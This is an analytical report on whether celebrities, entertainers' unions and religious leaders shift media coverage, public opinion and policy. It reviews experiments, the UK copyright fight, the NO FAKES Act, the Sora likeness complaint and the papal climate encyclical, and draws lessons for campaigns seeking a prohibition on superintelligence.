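Everyone had less success in newspapers, where a politician and a celebrity did best together. Clooney won 16 times out of 18 in broadcast news but only 4 times in newspapers. Each additional celebrity roughly doubled the odds of a win, whereas additional politicians made no clear difference. This suggests that having several famous signatories helps a statement, but no event in the data had more than six celebrities, so the data can't be used to compare 100 names with 800.

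These percentages probably somewhat overstate celebrities' influence. Harvey counted joint events once for each participant, which turned 88 events into 123 observations that aren't independent. Many of the celebrities had also worked on their issues for years and knew how to stage an event. A spike in stories on a particular day doesn't prove who caused it. One spike followed a papal remark about condoms but coincided with promising trial results for a gel against HIV, and Harvey thinks both contributed.

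Bono and the musician Bob Geldof edited Toronto's *Globe and Mail* for a day in May 2010, and Canadian coverage of debt and AIDS in Africa rose by 13.5 stories from a usual level of 2. Part of that rise was built into the measurement, because the *Globe and Mail* was one of the four Canadian newspapers in which Harvey counted stories.

### Why a spike may not matter much

Thrall and colleagues studied hundreds of celebrities and 53 environmental groups in 2008 and concluded that people overstate celebrities' power to make news. They argued that celebrities mainly help the groups they support in other ways.

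This is compatible with Harvey's results. According to a count that Harvey takes partly from Thrall and colleagues, about 63% of celebrities support some cause, and those on a Forbes list of the most powerful support about four each. That is far too much activity for most of it to make the news. Harvey looked at days when very famous people did something designed to attract attention, so a group that adds an actor to its website is unlikely to get the coverage Clooney got when he was arrested.

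The two studies are also consistent if the bursts of coverage are short. Suppose an issue normally gets 5.7 broadcast stories a day, and a celebrity adds 18 on each of two days. Coverage roughly quadruples on those days, but the yearly total of about 2,100 stories rises by only 36, or less than 2%. Harvey notes that stories often ran for longer than his two-day window, so he may have underestimated the total. He chose the short window to keep one event separate from the next, so he can't tell from this design whether an issue gets more coverage months later.

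Celebrities can also provide access to officials. John Prendergast, an activist who worked with Clooney on Sudan and had once served on the National Security Council staff, said he wouldn't have got 45 minutes with Obama without Clooney. Harvey thinks Bono succeeded despite losing the contest for coverage in 2003. The US went on to spend $18.8 billion on its global AIDS programme between 2004 and 2008, more than the $15 billion it had pledged. It's hard to know how much credit Bono deserves, because Bush had announced the programme before the contest began.

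Celebrities can also draw attention to events organized by others. Nownes, in *Can Celebrities Set the Agenda?*, cites research by Atkinson and DeWitt which found that congressional hearings with celebrities were several times more likely to get media coverage than hearings without them. Some of the gap may arise because committees invite celebrities to hearings that would have been newsworthy anyway.

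### Whether readers come to see the issue as more important

Coverage helps a campaign more if the audience comes to care about the issue. Nownes tested this in late 2018 with 562 university students, who took part for course credit. He randomly assigned them to four groups:

- The control group read nothing about health care.
- A second group read an invented news story that called health care one of the most important issues facing the country.
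- A third group read the same story with added quotations from Peyton Manning, a retired football star who had attended the University of Tennessee and was very popular in the area.
- The last group solved word puzzles that contained terms such as "surgeon" and "physician".

Manning's words came from a speech he gave to health care managers in 2016. The puzzles tested a common theory that the news influences people's priorities simply by bringing a subject to the top of their minds. If that were enough, the puzzles should have worked about as well as the stories.

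| Group | Students | Called health care the single most important problem | Average importance, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 138 | 7.2% | 2.58 |
| Plain story | 134 | 11.2% | 2.65 |
| Story with Manning | 158 | 16.5% | 2.73 |
| Word puzzles | 132 | 2.3% | 2.62 |

The puzzles didn't make people rank the subject higher, so merely thinking about a subject doesn't seem to be enough. Nownes suspects that readers judge an issue's importance by who talks about it, so they assume health care must matter if someone like Manning bothers to discuss it.

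The students who read about Manning were clearly more likely than the control group to name health care. But the control group hadn't read any story, so this comparison mixes Manning's effect with the story's. The fairer comparison is between the two stories, and there the gap is only 5.3 points:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √( 0.165 × 0.835 / 158 + 0.112 × 0.888 / 134 )

This comes to 7.9 points, so chance could easily have produced the whole gap. Nownes still concludes that the Manning story was also more effective than the plain one. His evidence is mixed. One test of the importance ratings found no clear difference between the two stories, and another favoured the Manning story only under a more lenient standard.

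The groups also differed more than they should have. In the Manning group, 59% said they followed politics most of the time, compared with 43% of the control group, and 80% came from Tennessee, compared with 65%. Once Nownes adjusted for political interest, party, age and a few other traits, the difference in results between the Manning and control groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. He didn't adjust for home state, which could matter because Manning is a local hero in Tennessee.

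Even if the effect is real, it may be weaker outside the experiment, because the students answered minutes after reading a story they had been told to read. Someone scrolling through the news could skip the story or read several others soon afterwards. Nownes acknowledges that a single exposure can't show a lasting effect, and calls his effects "far from huge". But one article is also much less exposure than the public gets from a celebrity who campaigns for years.

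This kind of effect would help the campaign against superintelligence if it held outside the laboratory, because few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

Celebrity news may reach people who are unlikely to act. *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement* (Markham, 2014) found that the people most interested in celebrity were the least likely to take part in politics, even though they also followed the main stories of the day. This is a correlation, and an actor's appeal can also reach people who don't care about celebrities. But legislators will hear more from a small group that writes to them than from a much larger audience that only remembers Prince Harry commenting on AI.

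### Changing minds about Syria and same-sex marriage

Harvey also ran an experiment on persuasion with 831 respondents, most of them adult students in the Kansas City area. Across eight issues, everyone first read a balanced summary. The control group then answered the questions, while the others first read a short argument that Harvey attributed either to a named celebrity or to an unnamed "noted celebrity". The unnamed version separates the effect of a particular name from the effect of the argument. To test whether it mattered which side a celebrity took, Harvey attributed statements on both sides to some celebrities who had never made them.

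One issue was US military intervention in Syria. Support in the control group averaged 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who read an argument for intervention, support averaged 3.20 when the argument came from Clooney and 2.80 when it came from Jolie. Among those who read an argument against it, support averaged 2.64 when the argument came from Clooney and 2.29 when it came from Jolie.

Jolie's effect against intervention is the most convincing of these. Support fell by nearly half a point when she made the argument, but didn't change when an unnamed celebrity made the same one. Clooney's effect in favour was about as large, but the unnamed celebrity also seemed to move people a little in that direction. With only around 50 people in each group, it's hard to say how much of the change came from Clooney rather than the argument. Harvey also counts Clooney as persuasive against intervention,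 but the raw averages for that comparison differ by less than a tenth of a point, and the result becomes significant only after adjustments for age, party and other traits.

On same-sex marriage, a short paragraph attributed to the comedian Ellen DeGeneres raised average support for legalisation from 3.71 to 4.00. Lady Gaga and the football player Tim Tebow, who is popular with conservative Christians, had no clear effect when they argued for it, but Tebow lowered support to 3.05 when he argued against it. These shifts are noticeable for such a short text, though Harvey, like Nownes, measured them immediately.

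The celebrities were less successful at making people willing to act. Neither Clooney nor Jolie made respondents clearly more willing to vote for an official who favoured intervention, and there was only weak evidence that they made people less willing when they argued against it. None of the celebrities increased willingness to give money to groups that supported same-sex marriage or to vote for candidates who did. Some respondents' handwritten comments suggest why. One wrote "I'm poor" beside a question about donations, and an endorsement can do little about a lack of money. Since Harvey asked only about intentions, the effect on real votes and donations could be even smaller.

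According to Nownes, Jackson found that a celebrity's support for a cause can increase young people's support for it. Nownes also cites two studies in which Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in 2008 improved his standing among Democratic voters. Obama was then running against other Democrats, so those voters couldn't use party labels to choose a candidate, much as people can't use party labels to judge an AI policy that neither party has claimed.

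Advertising research is a weaker guide. Nownes describes a brain-scanning study in which 23 women saw pictures of shoes paired with famous or unknown faces. The famous faces activated a region involved in forming positive associations, which suggests that good feelings about a celebrity can transfer to a product. But people usually give shoe advertisements little thought, and psychologists have long thought that attractiveness matters most when people aren't thinking hard. Harvey gave his respondents reasons on both sides to make them think, and the public would hear at least that much argument about a ban on a major technology.

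### When celebrities persuade

Harvey's celebrities failed on many of the eight issues. To find out when they succeed, he looked at 61 combinations of a celebrity, a question and a side of the argument, and scored each as a win or a loss. Four things went with winning, although the evidence for the last two is weaker:

- Respondents in a separate survey thought that the celebrity's talents and work made them an authentic spokesperson on the issue.
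- More Americans named the issue, or something close to it, as the country's most important problem.
- The celebrity had founded or joined more organisations that worked on the issue.
- The issue divided the parties less.

This list warrants caution, partly because its 61 combinations came from only ten celebrities and eight issues, and several used answers from the same people. Most issues scored between 0 and 3.5 for importance, but same-sex marriage scored 6.5 and Syria 5, so the apparent benefit of importance may depend mostly on these two. Harvey also used a generous standard for a win, which could have produced up to three wins by chance even if no celebrity had persuaded anyone.

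**Liking the celebrity.** An experiment from autumn 2009 found that celebrity appeals could increase people's engagement with an issue, but this often depended on how much they liked the celebrity and how important they already thought the issue was. Harvey's evidence is less clear. He reports that on same-sex marriage, people who liked the celebrity were more likely to move towards the celebrity's position. But in his own table, people who felt warmer towards the celebrity were more supportive of legalisation even when the celebrity argued against it. A likelier explanation is that people who like Lady Gaga tend to support same-sex marriage anyway. On Syria, liking the celebrity made no detectable difference. One respondent called Bono a "great guy" but disagreed with him about debt relief.

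A celebrity's fit with an issue seems to help persuasion sometimes, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. DeGeneres, who is gay and has publicly supported gay rights, was the only celebrity who raised support for same-sex marriage. Respondents rated her more credible on the subject than Obama, at 3.98 to 3.19 out of 5. They also rated the singer Elton John, who founded an AIDS charity, more credible on AIDS than any of the politicians, but he had no measurable effect on their opinions. Clooney and Jolie had made no public statements on Syria, and respondents found them less credible on it than Obama or Hillary Clinton, yet both changed respondents' answers.

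If ties to organisations matter, most entertainers who signed the superintelligence statement are at a disadvantage. Harvey's scale gives three points for each relevant organisation a person founded and one for each they joined. Bono scored 23, while someone whose only link to AI policy is a signature would score zero.

People who have made up their minds are hard to persuade. Republicans were much less supportive of same-sex marriage whichever celebrity's views they read, and several respondents answered the questions on gun control with slogans. Many people don't yet have firm views on superintelligence, which is mildly encouraging for AI campaigners. But some of the opinions a celebrity changes will be weakly held, so another celebrity could change them back.

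**Backlash.** Celebrities can lose support by endorsing a cause. When Harvey falsely told a conservative respondent that Tebow favoured same-sex marriage, the respondent wrote that he had lost a lot of respect for Tebow if this was true. He evidently blamed the celebrity rather than reconsidering the issue. Harvey's averages could easily miss a backlash against the policy itself, because they may not change if supporters become keener and opponents more hostile. Researchers would have to examine the two groups separately. The superintelligence statement carries some risk of backlash, since many Americans strongly dislike Steve Bannon and many others dislike Prince Harry and Meghan.

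### Whom people trust on AI safety

The most direct evidence about messengers on AI comes from a poll in which the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and international bodies ranked highest, and researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were also among the most trusted. About one in five respondents trusted no one.

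The people most likely to say they trust no one were those who might otherwise be receptive to a warning. Thirty percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact gave this answer, as did 35% of people who had never used AI and 29% of conservatives. People who were "not bought in" to superhuman AI were also more likely to trust no one than people who were ambiguous or bought in. A campaign may struggle to persuade these people that anyone has a solution worth supporting, even though they don't need to be persuaded that AI is dangerous.

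Company executives have low standing overall, but people who scored low on knowledge of what AI can do trusted executives and engineers at AI companies as much as researchers at universities and non-profits. When AI company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, they may therefore have reached some people whom the industry's usual critics don't. Their request also went against their apparent commercial interest, which could have made it more believable, although some people will have suspected a publicity stunt.

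These results are convenient for the institute, because it wants a prohibition and many of the best-known supporters of one are university researchers. But it's not surprising that people who want guidance on a technical subject turn to those who study it.

People may say they trust professors and still be more affected by an actor they admire. In Harvey's experiment, a celebrity's credibility on an issue didn't predict whether they changed anyone's mind. People may also never hear about the professors, since headlines about the superintelligence statement seldom named its scientists.

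This evidence gives some support to mixing entertainers and scientists on a list of signatories, but it comes from Syria and health care, so it can't show how readers would respond to the combination on AI. Researchers could test that by showing random groups the same proposal for a ban, either with no endorser or with one of five: an unnamed celebrity, a named celebrity, a scientist, a politician, or the head of an AI company. If about 60% of people support the ban without an endorser, each group would need around 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. The six groups would total about 9,000 people, about eleven times as many as Harvey had for all eight of his issues.

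## Entertainers' campaigns on copyright and likeness

Actors have no more at stake in superintelligence than anyone else, but they have a lot at stake when an AI company trains on their films or lets strangers make videos with their faces. In those disputes they often have the support of a union and a legal claim. Entertainers' campaigns on copyright and likeness have got further than open letters on AI risk usually do. The British government gave up its preferred copyright policy, a US Senate committee unanimously approved a bill, and OpenAI tightened restrictions on a video tool within weeks. But by early December 2026, neither country had passed the national law the campaigners wanted.

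### The British fight over training data

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers copy protected works for training unless the owners opted out. The consultation ran until 25 February 2025 (dates from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government preferred this option to the three others, which were to leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, or create a broad exception with no opt-out. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney opposed the plan. An opt-out requires artists to object, and they may not know that a company has copied their work.

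Campaigners sought to change the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government already had before Parliament, rather than wait for a copyright bill. Beeban Kidron, a former film producer who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed the amendment. It would have required AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on and given the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, powers to enforce this, as the law firm BCLP's *AI and Copyright* explains. Disclosure mattered because artists can hardly charge AI companies for using their work if they can't tell that it was used.

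Both houses of Parliament have to agree on the same text, so a disputed bill goes back and forth between them. The elected House of Commons rejected the amendment, saying its wording could force the government to spend public money on enforcement. Kidron then took out the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", according to the publishers' trade body PPA (2025). The Lords passed this weaker version on 19 May 2025. The vote was 287 to 118, and it was the third time they had put a disclosure amendment into the bill, the trade publication PYMNTS reported. MPs took it out again. On 2 June the Lords voted 242 to 116 for another version, according to PYMNTS's *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament* (2025). Support among the peers who voted fell slightly, from 71% to 68%.

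The government lost five votes in the Lords, according to PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes, But Battle Over Copyright and AI Transparency* (2025), but its bill still passed on 11 June without the amendment. The Lords can delay a government bill but are reluctant to block one. According to a Westminster Brief transcript, a peer who is also a composer reminded the House in the final debate that he and Kidron had not wanted to "collapse" the bill. Famous supporters may have helped keep the dispute in the news, but the government kept its majority in the Commons.

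The campaigners did get some concessions:

- The government had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright. It cut its own deadline from twelve months to nine and promised a progress statement in between, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*.
- A minister told MPs that the report would also cover models trained overseas, and how and by whom the rules should be enforced. Both subjects came from Kidron's amendment, as he acknowledged in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief (2025).

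These duties only require the government to produce documents, and governments tend to accept such duties when they don't want to concede anything more. But the duties kept the issue on the policy agenda and set a deadline for ministers to address it.

### What the government has done since

The progress statement, published in December 2025, showed little support for the opt-out, the government's preferred option. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) reports that 88% of the 10,112 responses submitted through the online survey backed licences in all cases and 3% backed the opt-out. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures are weak evidence of British public opinion, but ministers could see from them how many organised opponents they had and how few people would defend the policy.

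On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The timing partly supports crediting the musicians with this change. Sources close to her predecessor had already said in May 2025, while the Lords were voting, that the opt-out was only one of several options under consideration, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). But by then officials had also had the consultation responses for over two months. Publishers, photographers and writers opposed the plan too, and the government might well have retreated even if no famous singers had campaigned against it.

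The retreat is also incomplete. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads all four options as still under consideration. Clementine Collett, who wrote the Cambridge report that News Anyway covered in December, says technology companies are still lobbying for an exception. On disclosure, ministers have promised only to look at best practice. They repeated this in August 2026 in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose and had 10,463 signatures. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee on communications, had said in May that best practice would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement".

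Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July and convened a summit on AI and the creative industries in Manchester on 9 October. Organisers planned to unveil draft "Manchester Principles" there, based on permission, attribution and penalties that make breaking the rules cost more than following them. Before the summit, Burnham had not clearly set out his own policy, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). Four days after it, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she notes that the government has "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take" and asks which minister is in charge of the subject.

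Creators have mostly defended the existing law, but it may protect them less than they hope. The government's report concluded that several stages of developing an AI model probably infringe copyright if a company carries them out in Britain without permission. But the largest developers mostly train their models elsewhere, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out, and it's unclear whether bringing a foreign-trained model into Britain infringes copyright. The photo agency Getty Images has raised that question in its case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Lewis Silkin doesn't expect the Court of Appeal to answer it before 2027.

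### Rights over a voice and a face

Copyright covers a recording or a film, but not the way a singer sounds, so American performers have also asked for a legal right over digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, acted early. In March 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which added the voice to a state law that already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. It took effect that July. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on digital replicas, one about performers' contracts and the other about dead performers. He signed them at the Los Angeles headquarters of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, according to the union's timeline.

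The NO FAKES Act would give every individual, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People and companies that produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). The lead Senate sponsors are Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware. The House version also has one sponsor from each party.

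Performers lobbied for the NO FAKES Act in person. Earlier in 2026, Grammy winners and nominees met 40 members of Congress, including some from the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Recording Academy (2026), which awards the Grammys. More than 16,000 performers signed an open letter from SAG-AFTRA, according to No Film School's *16,000+ Actors Sign SAG-AFTRA Letter Demanding Congress Pass the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June.

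LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) lists that committee vote as the latest action, and no vote by the full Senate or House seems to have followed. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, with no recorded vote, as it did with a boxing bill after the November election, according to Goldberg's *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*. But a single senator can block this by objecting. Three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free speech concerns about NO FAKES even as the committee approved it, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, since satire and documentaries also imitate real people, and a platform that fears lawsuits may remove lawful videos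 along with the fakes.

British performers have less legal protection. They have "no direct protections" against replicas, a media lawyer told the Guardian, according to Anews' *Actors urge UK government to introduce legal protections against AI deepfakes* (2026), although the law does ban fake intimate images. In November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter calling for "personality rights" over voice, likeness, movements and mannerisms. More than 6,100 people had signed it, including Cate Blanchett, Judi Dench and Stephen Fry, according to Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes*. The government had planned to consult on replicas in summer 2026 and now intends to start by the end of the year.

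### The Sora complaint

OpenAI moved much faster than either legislature. When it released its video generator Sora 2 to invited users in autumn 2025, some videos used the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and face without his consent or payment. He alerted the union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. In the statement, which appears in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and announced stronger safeguards.

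This concession was fairly easy for OpenAI to make. Its policy had required people to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness, so the union was asking the company to enforce an existing rule. Engineers could make the change without new legislation. The joint statement is weaker evidence than an independent test of the tool would be, because all its signatories wanted to announce progress.

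Studios objected separately to the use of their characters. One user, for example, had shown SpongeBob SquarePants making illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association complained that videos infringing its members' films and shows had spread widely. According to MPR News (2025), SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. Kidron asked for disclosure to address the same problem, since it would have made the companies do some of the searching.

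### Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the Creators Coalition on AI

Most of these campaigns are tied to a single union or bill. The Creators Coalition on AI, launched in December 2025, instead tries to unite Hollywood's separate trades. Its 18 founders include the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the director Daniel Kwan, and more than 500 actors, writers, producers, executives and crew members signed up at the start, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The coalition wants consent and pay for the use of creative work in AI training, protection for jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and a continued place for human creativity. It does not oppose AI outright, according to The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*.

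The organisers of the Creators Coalition on AI spent more than six months talking to unions, guilds, studios and agencies before going public, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. In June 2026 the coalition began a series of quarterly public updates, listed by Sundance Collab as *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026). It can't call a strike or negotiate actors' contracts, so it depends on the organisations it brings together.

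Gordon-Levitt had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* two months before the coalition's launch. When he signed it, he complained about what companies do with AI, such as serving people advertisements. At the launch he also criticized companies' conduct, saying that the threat came "not from generative AI as a technology, but from the unethical business practices" of many big AI companies. He seems to see the two campaigns as one dispute over who gets to decide how companies use AI, so his support for a ban on superintelligence may have less to do with loss of control than the computer scientists' support does.

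### Why these campaigns got further than a statement

| Campaign | Demand | Existing legal claim | Visible injury | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British copyright campaign | No opt-out exception, and a disclosure duty in a bill before Parliament | Copyright | Companies trained on works without paying | Opt-out no longer preferred, no disclosure duty |
| NO FAKES Act | A federal right over digital replicas | Likeness laws in some states | Fake songs, videos and images of real people | Unanimous committee approval, apparently no floor vote |
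| Sora complaint | Protection from unauthorised replicas in one product | Likeness laws in some states | Videos of Cranston | Stronger safeguards within weeks |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A prohibition, with no bill attached | None | None so far from superintelligence itself | No federal prohibition |

The number of signatures doesn't explain the difference. Equity's letter had about 6,100 and SAG-AFTRA's had 16,000, while the superintelligence statement eventually passed 130,000. The trade campaigns made specific requests that an official or a company could agree to, and they had victims who could briefly describe how they had been harmed. In an earlier survey by Collett, 59% of British novelists said they knew companies had used their work to train AI without permission or payment.

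Performers have also applied pressure through their unions. SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules on digital replicas in their contracts with the studios. Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* reports that in December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. Refusing to work is a serious threat to a producer with a half-finished film, but it works only against employers, and OpenAI can train a model without employing actors.

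These advantages occurred together, so four cases can't show which of them mattered most. The requests were also much smaller than a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI can block Bryan Cranston's likeness and carry on with its business, whereas the statement's signatories want it to give up its main goal. The British creators succeeded when they defended an existing law against a change, but failed when they asked for a new duty. The failed request is the closer comparison, because companies may go on building superintelligence until someone passes a new law.

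A campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence could copy some of these tactics. It could back a particular bill and cite the Hugging Face break-in as an injury, though a less vivid one than the theft of a performer's likeness. Legal claims would be harder to find because nobody can sue over a machine that doesn't exist. The nearest equivalent of a performers' strike would be for the engineers who build the models to refuse to work. Some of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, which is a much smaller step than stopping work.

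### Allies or a distraction?

People who worry mainly about extinction might object that these campaigns divert attention to one industry's income. Legislators have limited time for AI, and a senator who votes for NO FAKES can tell voters that he has dealt with the problem. AI companies could also meet every demand in this section, by paying for their training data and blocking unauthorised replicas, and still build superintelligence. Critics of the 2023 pause letter made the reverse complaint, that talk of future AI distracted from harm already under way.

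Payment could give creators a reason to want AI companies to grow. According to News Anyway, Bloomsbury is reportedly offering a 20% royalty on AI licensing to authors who opt in, and HarperCollins is rumoured to split its fees equally with authors. Authors who earn money this way have more to lose from a ban. The sums are probably too small to change many minds yet, and some authors complain that they can't tell from their royalty statements who has paid for what.

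A counterargument is that these campaigns bring in lasting allies. A singer who signs a statement on superintelligence may do nothing more, but a union whose members' jobs are at risk has staff, membership fees and a reason to keep lobbying every year. Its lobbyists get to know the lawmakers who handle AI, and those contacts could help other campaigns. Entertainers' demands also overlap slightly with demands for oversight of superintelligence, since a regulator that could make developers disclose their training data would gain some experience in supervising them.

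There is evidence that performers stay involved in creative rights, since Blanchett backed both the Creators Coalition and Equity's letter, about a year apart. There is much less evidence that creative rights lead anyone to care about superintelligence. Fry and Gordon-Levitt have supported both causes, but they signed the superintelligence statement before Equity's letter or the coalition's launch, so they aren't examples of people moving from copyright to long-term risk. The objection is no better supported, because nobody seems to have measured whether a week of news about deepfakes reduces interest in anything else. If Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, performers who wanted only their own protection will have little reason to keep campaigning about AI, so it will be easier to judge whether creative rights lead performers to wider concerns.

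## Religious leaders and AI policy

Performers may lose interest in AI once a law protects their voices and faces. Churches will probably stay involved longer, because they treat AI as part of their teaching on work, war and human dignity. They also have congregations that meet every week, and some employ staff to lobby lawmakers. Several clergy signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published a long letter on AI that called for strict regulation. Nobody seems to have measured whether these appeals changed what people think about AI. The closest evidence comes from Pope Francis's 2015 letter on climate change, which seems to have raised concern a little, mainly among Catholics, while many conservatives resisted it.

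### Pope Francis's letter on climate change

An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope. The Catholic Church expects its members to sincerely embrace the teaching, but Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) point out in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* that some of the more specific claims can count as "prudential judgments", which leave Catholics more room to disagree.

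Pope Francis published the encyclical *Laudato Si'* on 18 June 2015. He wrote that scientists largely agreed the climate was warming, and he called protecting the environment a religious duty. American Catholics were divided by party on climate change before the encyclical came out. At that time, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed in climate change and blamed human activity for it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*.

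Edward Maibach and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities interviewed a panel of Americans before and after Pope Francis's letter on climate change, and called the change they saw "the Francis effect". The National Catholic Reporter covered their results. Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, used Annenberg telephone surveys and were much more doubtful about the letter's influence. *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*, by Jacobs, describes an experiment by Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues.

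| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maibach and colleagues | About 900 adults, interviewed in February–March and again in September–October 2015 | The same people before and after | Belief that warming is happening rose 10 points among Catholics and 4 among all Americans |
| Li and colleagues | 1,381 interviews a week before the letter and 1,374 two weeks after it | People who had heard of the letter and people who hadn't | No broad rise in concern; liberals who knew of the letter were more concerned, conservatives who knew of it were less |
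| Schonfeld and Winter-Levy | Apparently the same panel as Maibach's | Catholics who attend church weekly and everyone else | Churchgoing Catholics moved further towards supporting action |
| Schuldt and colleagues | 1,212 adults online in May 2016 | A random half reminded of the pope and a half that wasn't | 51% against 46% saw climate change as a moral issue |

Maibach's team asked people directly whether the pope had influenced them. A third of Catholics said he had, and half of those (about one Catholic in six) said they had become more concerned. But only 4% of Catholics said their views on warming had changed in the past year. People seem not to be very good at reporting what influenced them, so the before-and-after answers are better evidence.

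These answers suggest that the pope had some influence. If Catholics made up about a fifth of the panel, belief that warming was happening rose by 10 points among Catholics and only about 2.5 among everyone else. Concern rose by 11 points among Catholics and about 7 among everyone else. The panel had perhaps 180 Catholics, so chance could explain much of either gap. The second interviews also came after Francis's visit to the United States that September, so the results also reflect the visit and anything else that happened over the summer. Barry Rabe of the University of Michigan, who helped run another poll that autumn, found that drought and people's own observations of the weather had also affected opinion.

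### Did churchgoing Catholics change their minds?

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to separate the pope's influence from everything else. They reasoned that Catholics who go to church every week were the likeliest to hear about the letter and take it seriously, so they calculated:

effect = change among weekly churchgoing Catholics − change among everyone else

If a drought makes everybody more worried by the same amount, it cancels out. The method assumes that nothing other than the pope affected churchgoing Catholics differently from the comparison group. It may also underestimate his influence, because many people in the comparison group heard his message.

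Churchgoing Catholics became more likely than others to say that Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more about warming, and this result was statistically significant. They also became more likely to see warming as a religious issue, but this result fell slightly short of significance, since chance would produce one this strong about 7 times in 100 if the letter had no effect. The letter had little effect on whether Catholics overall believed that warming was happening. A change appeared only among churchgoing Catholics who had doubted it beforehand. That result also fell slightly short, at about 8 times in 100, and the panel of 900 may have included only a dozen or so such people.

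This study supports Maibach's, but it doesn't confirm it independently. It cites work by Maibach's team for details of the survey, and the dates match, so both studies appear to have used the same panel. If that panel happened to include some unusually persuadable Catholics, both would be wrong in the same direction.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also asked whether the pope had persuaded people by changing their beliefs about the facts or their sense of duty. Support for action rose most among people who had become more certain that warming was real. Coming to see it as a religious issue made less difference. They conclude that beliefs about the facts mattered more, which is plausible, but the two measures weren't equally good. Respondents rated their certainty on a nine-point scale but had only three possible answers on whether warming was a religious issue, and a cruder scale tends to make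 a relationship harder to detect.

A pope may find it harder to change public opinion on superintelligence than on climate change. Pope Francis could cite a scientific consensus on climate change, but experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be, so a religious leader has to rely more on the moral argument.

### Cross-pressure and the conservative reaction

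A person is under cross-pressure when two authorities they trust disagree. Conservative American Catholics were in this position in 2015, when Pope Francis urged action on climate change and most politicians in their party opposed it. They could move towards the pope's view or decide that he didn't know much about climate. Li and colleagues found that conservative Catholics tended to do the second, giving Francis less credibility on climate change, although Catholics in general gave him more than non-Catholics did. Similarly, a respondent in Harvey's celebrity experiment lost respect for Tim Tebow instead of reconsidering same-sex marriage.

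Li went further and said that the letter had "backfired" with conservatives, because those who had heard of it were less concerned about climate change than those who hadn't. This doesn't follow. People who follow politics closely tend to hold more partisan views, and they are also more likely to have heard of an encyclical. Suppose there are 100 conservatives who follow politics closely and 100 who don't, and their average concern about the climate is 3 and 5 out of 10. If 60 of the keen followers and 20 of the others hear of the letter, the average is:

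- among the 80 who heard of it, (60 × 3 + 20 × 5) / 80 = 3.5
- among the 120 who didn't, (40 × 3 + 80 × 5) / 120 = 4.3

Conservatives who had heard of the letter would then look 0.8 points less concerned, even though it hadn't changed anyone's mind. The same process could make liberals who had heard of it look more concerned. A real backlash is possible, but showing one would require interviewing the same conservatives before and after they heard of the letter.

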